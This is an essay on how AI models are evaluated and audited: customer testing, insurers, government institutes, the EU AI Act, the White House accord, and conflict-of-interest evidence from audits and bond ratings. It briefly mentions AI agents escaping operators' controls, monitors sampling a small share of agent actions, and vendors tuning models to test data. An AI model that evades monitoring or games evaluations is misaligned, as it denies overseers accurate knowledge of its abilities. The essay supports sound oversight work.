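A licensee that reaches a model through an API can measure how well it does a particular job, what it costs and how fast it answers, but the licensee cannot read the training records or stop the developer from changing the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reports that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Few businesses need a model for this task, but a customer whose product depended on the March behaviour would have had to discover the change for itself.

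Customers can often choose a dated version of a model that the developer promises not to alter, though the developer eventually retires it. They can also repeat a fixed test. A bank might keep 1,000 past customer complaints with agreed answers and run them through the model every week. If the model normally gets 95% right, its score would usually stay within about 1.4 points of that, so a fall to 94% might be chance, but a fall to 91% would need an explanation. With only 100 complaints, the score would ordinarily vary by more than four points in either direction, and the bank could easily miss the fall to 91%.

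The licence can require the developer to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one. An audit clause can allow the customer, or an auditor it chooses, to inspect the developer's records. Few customers can negotiate all of this. Tobey and colleagues note that AI vendors may offer their services "as-is", with no strong warranties. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act helps banks and other financial firms by requiring their contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

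American bank regulators softened their approach in April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The new guidance covers models that a bank buys. Even if a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the regulators recommend that the bank, or an outsider it hires, validate the model. They consider it good practice to understand the model's design and development data, check its outputs against what later happened, and record any changes the bank made to suit its own business. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation, they suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely.

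This guidance is not compulsory. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so it does not cover a bank's use of Claude or ChatGPT.

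The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners, who review how banks manage risk. The OCC tells them to focus more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can move customers' money may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights a point especially important to licensees, the OCC's recognition that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or third parties can change its behaviour.

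This framework creates no new duties either, but examiners can still ask questions that banks may find hard to answer. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators have asked banks how they limit their AI agents, whether they can trace the agents' decisions and how they would shut them down. Some banks may not even know which AI models they use. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a vendor may have added AI to a bank's software in a routine update, in which case the bank could be using a model it neither chose nor tested.

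Large customers can compare several suppliers before choosing one. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for Apple's next generation of models. They said Apple had chosen Google's technology "after careful evaluation" as the most capable foundation. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had reported the previous November that Apple compared Google with Anthropic, judged Anthropic's model better, and preferred Google for financial reasons. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Apple did not publish test results that would settle the matter. The public cannot tell how much weight Apple gave to safety, or whether a rejected model had a fault that other customers should know about.

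### Sharing the cost of tests

If every buyer tests for itself, much of the work is repeated. A thousand hospitals that each spent $50,000 on testing the same model would spend $50 million, and many would ask it the same questions. A small clinic would probably have neither the money nor a statistician. A hospital that found a dangerous fault might choose another supplier, leaving the other 999 to find the fault themselves. The Michigan researchers published their results, but a buyer under a confidentiality agreement often cannot do so.

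Buyers can deal with much of this by testing together. European banks and insurers already do something similar through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose members jointly audit the big cloud providers. Each provider answers to one team instead of dozens, and the members have more bargaining power than any would alone. Hospitals or law firms could examine a developer's records together in the same way, share the results and publish at least the serious faults.

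Pooling also makes rare faults easier to find. If a hospital tries a model on 300 cases and sees no dangerous answers, it can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1%. If ten hospitals each tried 300 comparable cases and none saw a dangerous answer, together they could lower that limit to 0.1%. For a model that handles 100,000 cases a year, the limit would fall from 1,000 dangerous answers a year to 100.

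A shared test cannot replace every local one, as the sepsis model shows. Hospitals could jointly test whether a model invents drug doses, for example. Each hospital could then test the model on a smaller set of its own records. A small clinic may be unable to do even that, and would have to rely on the shared results and those from a larger hospital with similar patients.

Insurers have another reason to commission tests, because they pay for failures at many companies at once. In 1894, American fire insurers backed a Chicago laboratory to test electrical equipment. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on appliances. An AI insurer could refuse cover or charge more for models that had not passed a recognised test. A small business would not need to understand the test, because its premium would reflect the result.

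Some insurers have started to consider evaluations of AI when they write policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. If a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time fell to 85%, the policy might cover the resulting claims. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to audits against it. Katten reports that in acquisitions, underwriters may ask about training data, security and model performance before they insure a seller's warranties.

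Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left large gaps in cover. The lawsuits should increase demand for insurance, but insurers have only a few years of claims to use in working out which tests predict losses.

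Insurers also have a reason to test only for losses they might have to pay. If a policy covers a company for up to $25 million, a model that causes $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $25 million. Insurers could greatly improve tests for wrong invoices, leaked records and bad medical advice, but they have much less financial reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

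## The case for testing by public bodies

Insurers have little reason to test for the largest disasters, which would mostly harm people who neither released nor bought the model. Supporters of public testing want the government to act for these people, either by evaluating frontier models itself or by licensing those who do.

A government also has powers that private evaluators lack. Its scientists can use classified information to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. It can pass a law requiring developers to hand over their models, whereas METR or a hospital has to negotiate for access.

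### When other industries rely on public auditors

In the United States, public bodies help write the tests for an aircraft, collect the evidence and judge it. For a radio device, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to explain such differences and work out who should audit advanced AI.

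They propose that policymakers use three steps to decide who should audit a model. First, the policymaker judges how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if third parties could suffer severe harm, if the risk is uncertain, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the information is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor it appoints. Second, the policymaker considers who could do the work efficiently, given the staff, skills and access they have or could acquire. A public body can inspect a few dozen nuclear plants, for example, but not every new phone. Finally, the policymaker matches each part of the audit to a suitable auditor.

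If a government applied this method to a new Claude model, officials and specialists they appoint would test whether the model could help make a biological weapon. They would have deeper access and might work with senior Anthropic staff. Private firms would audit Anthropic's governance and security and run standard benchmarks. The government would accredit those firms and penalise poor work.

Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors. These included the four that make an audit critical, along with market concentration, the rarity of the skills needed and public attention.

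| What auditors examine | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries where the work is critical and a few companies dominate. But AI's place in this comparison ranges from just above financial securities to beyond nuclear plants, so we cannot use it to decide who should test AI. Someone who expects AI to cause catastrophes will want the arrangement used for nuclear plants, while those who expect ordinary product faults may prefer the one used for company accounts.

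Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who does the auditing but do not measure how well it works. This matters because a regulator can be heavily involved in an industry and still rely on the company for the most important judgement. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

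Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates are also rough. They took the number of public auditors in each industry and scaled it to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling aviation's 1,800 staff gave an estimate of 600 to 900 for AI, while scaling the 40 who audit nuclear cybersecurity gave as many as 2,000. The individual figures are less reliable than the broad conclusion that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI is as critical as these industries. They also assume a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people.

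### Testing that developers can refuse

The British government set up its institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after release, but it isn't a regulator, and it needs developers' agreement to access unreleased models.

The American counterpart began the same year under the same name, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

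In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that experts from other agencies can join the tests. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing when the companies signed them.

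President Trump added a separate arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Its threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

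The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The White House announced that the scheme was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

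On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for developers to use in handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls. The voluntary practices include using independent external auditors and assessing risks before a training run starts, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they also include notifying the government of incidents.

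### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee at each company is to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

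The companies choose and pay their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method. The auditors also only assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitor to review 5% of what its agents do, and the monitor does so, an auditor could report that the control works even if 5% is far too little.

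The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and creates no legal duty. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a deception case against a company that lied to customers about having had an audit, though skipping the audit would not itself be grounds for the case.

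The government and the signatories set dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for internal controls, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist.

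### What European and Californian rules require

European law gives a public body much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

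Signatories must appoint qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

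Both exceptions could end up covering many models. The developer initially judges whether its own model is similarly safe, and a small upgrade may look harmless until someone tests it. Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce, so if several companies release models in the same month, some may be unable to find one. A regulator could narrow the second exception by publishing a list of qualified evaluators and asking why a developer had not hired one.

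Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. If a company's documents leave doubt about compliance, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. It can require corrective measures, restrict a model's availability, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

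California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and report how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company can comply by reporting that none were involved. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let the public report misconduct. Enrolment is weaker than licensing because it identifies auditors but doesn't establish that they are competent.

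| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Who chooses and pays | What triggers it | What is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Government staff and specialists | The government | The developer's agreement | Nothing; the developer may refuse |
| US center | Government staff | The government | The developer's agreement | Nothing; the developer may refuse |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | The government | The developer's decision to take part | Nothing against a developer that stays out |
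| EU code | Independent evaluators | The developer chooses, and usually pays | Release of a model with systemic risk, with two exceptions | The AI Act's duties |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or its experts | The Commission | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Access, corrective measures and fines |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The company | The company's signature | Nothing under the accord |
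| SB 53 | Nobody in particular | The developer, if it uses an outsider | Release of a new frontier model | Disclosure |
| SB 813, as introduced | A private body designated by the state | The developer | The developer's wish for legal protection | The conditions of designation |
| AB 1405, as introduced | An enrolled auditor | Usually the company under audit | An audit required by another state law | Enrolment and rules of conduct |

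### The government as a buyer

A government can also make testing a condition of its own purchases, without a law that covers every developer. The White House Office of Management and Budget set American rules for this in two memoranda of April 2025. Before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, such as a model that largely decides who receives a benefit, it must test the model under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. The agency is responsible for the test, whoever supplies the model. If it doesn't comply, it must stop using the model unless its chief AI officer has waived the requirement.

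If a vendor withholds its code or data, the agency can query the model and study the outputs. It can also send test data to the vendor and receive the results, but this is much less reliable because a vendor that wanted the contract could tune the model to those examples, or run them several times and report the best score.

The companion memorandum directs agencies to secure contract terms that let them keep monitoring a model after they buy it. Neither memorandum covers national security systems. Both put duties on agencies, not developers, so a developer that dislikes a test can decline to sell.

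The rules mostly protect people affected by the government's own use of a model. A benefits office would check whether the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but it has no reason to check whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid. Cooperation between agencies could help, because one central test could cover dangers that no single office would examine. Edwards reports that CAISI worked with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, on ways to evaluate AI systems.

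A government can also use its position as a customer to press for weaker restrictions on a model. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian". The case is a reason to doubt that a government will always represent the people a model might harm.

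### Speed and secrecy

Many objections to public testing concern delay. A 90-day government review that began only when a model was finished would take up most of the roughly 110 days before its successor. On 21 May, Trump abandoned an earlier draft of his order, which included a 90-day review, because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. The Next Web described the review as mandatory, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as voluntary.

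The delay would be shorter if officials tested checkpoints while the developer was still training the model. When the final version arrived, they could then concentrate on what had changed. A law could also set a deadline after which the developer may proceed unless the evaluator has identified a specific danger. This would protect the developer from an agency that never finishes, though an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time.

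Secrecy is a harder problem, because a test of hacking ability has to stay partly secret, but outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess.

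That would bring a second set of experts into a secret process, though both would depend on the government for funding. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to the public but could be useful to the agency. A research center that worked for the same defence officials might share that interest. Publishing the criteria and the main conclusion for each model, but not the test questions, would give outsiders something to challenge.

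### Expertise and political control

The American center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Employing the hundreds that Stein and colleagues estimate would therefore require a much larger budget. A government can afford one if it wants to, as the British government has shown.

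Hiring is also difficult because most people who know frontier models well have worked for a frontier developer. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct the American center in April 2026. He lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST was acting director in November.

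The center also became less open. In August members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please AI companies. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence would do little to make up for results the public cannot read.

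Supporters of public testing can answer that Congress should protect the center by law, for example by giving its director a fixed term, guaranteeing its budget and requiring it to publish its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board has worked in a similar way since Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. It investigates accidents and publishes what it finds, but leaves regulation to others. Trump still dismissed the board's vice-chairman in May 2025, so a statute offers only partial protection.

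Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres strongly influenced how more than half of voters voted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is still unclear what legislation will follow.

### Licensed evaluators and an auditor of auditors

A government that lacks enough experts can license private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and leave licensed regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. If the government wanted fewer successful cyberattacks, for example, each regulator could choose its own tests but would lose its licence if its clients kept causing damage.

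Competing private regulators could attract people whom a government would struggle to hire, and would have a reason to develop better and cheaper tests. They would also have a reason to be lenient, because a developer could switch to a rival. Judging regulators by results works poorly for rare disasters. A careless regulator might approve dangerous models for ten years before one caused a catastrophe, and during that time it would look more efficient than its careful competitors.

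The government could instead inspect the evaluators' work before anything goes wrong. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial auditors in this way in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Firms that audit listed American companies must register with the board. Its inspectors review selected audits every year at firms with more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years at smaller ones. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, and the SEC oversees it.

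In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed, though the accounts themselves were not necessarily wrong. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the finding suggests that registration alone would not have ensured careful audits.

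For frontier AI, an inspector might review a firm's evaluation that found a model could not help an amateur make a virus. The inspector would read the transcripts, check how hard the firm had tried to draw out the model's abilities, and repeat a few tests. This would require access to the developer's records and enough expertise to recognise a weak test, but inspection still takes far fewer people than evaluating every model from the beginning.

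A body that inspects auditors, such as the PCAOB, can also be captured. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its employees used the lists to revise their work before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate would recruit from the same small group of people as the evaluators and developers, so it would need to impose long cooling-off periods and keep its choice of audits secret.

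The accounting model also fits AI imperfectly. The PCAOB can bar a bad audit firm because companies can hire another, but barring one of the few capable AI evaluators could leave developers with nobody to hire. Inspectors also usually review an audit after the company has published its accounts. The company can still correct and reissue them, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has released. For open-weight models, at least, the inspector would have to check the evaluation before release.

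## Whether the payer shapes the findings

Developers choose and pay the outsiders who check their controls under the White House accord, and they choose and usually pay their evaluators under the EU code. Critics expect these evaluators to be lenient with a client that might hire them again. An evaluator working for a buyer has different reasons to slant a report. The best measurements of how much the payer affects the findings come from pollution audits, factory inspections and bond ratings.

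### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

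- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules paid 24,000 on average, which was often less than the cost of taking the required samples.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
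- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them, so the new rules probably didn't just attract more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

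Gujarat already had two safeguards, but neither had prevented the false readings. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so their experiment is strong evidence for the whole package. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, or that central payment would work alone. They think the parts depended on one another. A plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor if there had been no back-checks, and even with back-checks, auditors would still have won business by being lenient if they had not been assigned to plants.

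### Factories that pay for their own inspections

Clothing and electronics brands send inspectors to their suppliers to look for blocked fire exits, child labour and unpaid wages. The brand pays for some inspections, and the supplier or its agent pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, or about 5.9 per inspection instead of 6.5. The study compared inspections of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, don't explain the gap.

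Short and colleagues included payment only as a control while studying other influences on inspectors, and nobody assigned the payer at random. Their interviews suggested that brands did not choose the payer based on a factory's record, which makes the result more credible. The researchers also had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that inspectors reported.

The effect looks much smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measure different things. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a factory that disliked its report probably couldn't replace the inspectors, whereas a plant in Gujarat could. If so, who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays.

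Familiarity and training mattered about as much as who paid. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine training courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the one associated with who paid. A developer should therefore worry about evaluators' familiarity and skill as well as who pays them. Familiarity is a particular concern with embedded evaluators, who may spend months beside the people they are assessing.

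### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

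The study covers corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. In a 2011 summary of it, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

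A higher rating may still be correct. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, compared with agencies that charged investors. The paper attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with agencies they have contracts with. Better information might explain why ratings rose on average, but it doesn't obviously explain why they rose only where S&P had more to gain. S&P probably raised some ratings to please issuers, even if the ratings became more informative overall.

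Charging investors can also distort ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The students gave a company higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from its success, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Students are not professional analysts, so this is weaker evidence than the bond data. But America's SEC has had similar concerns, and in 2013 it sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, partly for falsely denying that it knew which way its clients had bet.

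A company negotiating to buy a model has a reason to want bad findings, like a client who has bet against the model, because they lower the price. But if a hospital has already built its record system around a model, a bad finding would force it to start again, so it has a reason to want good findings, like a client who stands to gain from them.

### What transfers to AI

AI evaluators have few possible clients, so each client can supply a large share of an evaluator's income. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other income, would get 20% from each.

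Measurement is harder in AI than in pollution control. A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same outlet with the same equipment ten days later. If two teams disagree about whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, one may have written better prompts. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could agree to a narrow question, or stop trying to draw out the dangerous ability a few days early, without inventing a result. A back-check might not reveal why the evaluator found nothing. The 29% rate of false reports in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how often AI evaluators skew their findings.

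Gujarat could also cut off water and electricity to a plant that submitted no audit, so plants had a strong reason to accept the auditors that the researchers assigned. A developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it disliked its evaluator.

The people doing the evaluations also differ. Many of the auditors in Gujarat were apparently selling reports without taking all the measurements, while several leading AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff took the work because they worry about AI. These nonprofits have less reason to flatter a developer, but they may feel some pressure to find problems. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might lose interest in an evaluator that found nothing alarming for several years.

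### Shopping for a clean report

A company can get a misleading report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. If the company hires one evaluator, it gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it hires three and publishes only the most favorable report, it gets a clean one unless all three find the fault. The chance of all three finding it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the company gets a clean report about 66% of the time.

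The same three evaluations would be very informative if the company had to publish them all. To see how informative, suppose also that one model in five has such a fault and that evaluators never report a fault in a sound model.

| What the public sees | Chance of this if the model is faulty | Chance that the model is faulty, given this |
|---|---|---|
| A clean report from the only evaluator hired | 30% | 7% |
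| A clean report chosen from three | 66% | 14% |
| Three clean reports, with none withheld | 3% | Under 1% |

A reader who thinks the company hired one evaluator when it hired three will put the risk at half its true level.

These figures hold only if the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. If all three rely on the same public benchmark, they will tend to miss the same faults, and hiring two more will make less difference to the company or its readers. Real evaluators also raise false alarms, so a company with a bad report may have good reason to want a second opinion. It should publish both reports and explain why it trusts one more than the other.

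A developer can also choose an evaluator with a reputation for finding fewer faults. If one evaluator usually finds 90% of serious faults and another finds 50%, a developer that hires only the second has one report and nothing to withhold.

Outsiders would find it difficult to detect whether a developer had shopped for a favorable evaluator or withheld a report. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes don't disclose who their evaluators are. They want standard contract terms to make shopping harder. A public register would help more than contract terms with withheld reports, if developers had to enter each evaluation before it began. Readers could then see that a company had started three evaluations and published one.

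### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

The organisation that writes a test, like the one that runs it, can have a conflict of interest. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

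Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for transparency. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping some problems from OpenAI as a check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%, compared with the 25% reported in December. The gap does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the earlier test may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch also published the lower score despite the funding. But readers in December could not take OpenAI's role into account when they judged the higher score.

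Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies were already partners. They announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a business group together. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture's other business with Anthropic would disqualify it under the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter. A report that damaged Claude's reputation could hurt Accenture's own sales.

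Financial regulation offers a precedent. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act severely restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Rating agencies were less restricted. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services, which the article treats as a continuing source of conflict of interest.

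Accenture would easily pass a test based on how much of an evaluator's revenue comes from one contract. It takes in about $70 billion a year, so a $5 million evaluation would be less than a hundredth of one percent of its revenue. The same contract would equal more than a third of the contributions METR received in 2024. A rule based only on fees would therefore favour the large consultancy, even though it has other business to protect. Regulators would have to consider both the fees and the evaluator's other business interests.

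Goodfire has a different kind of conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners now know that OpenAI might pay billions for it, and a harsh public report could make another offer less likely. This matters less while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, who want to know about faults. It would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that a model was safe.

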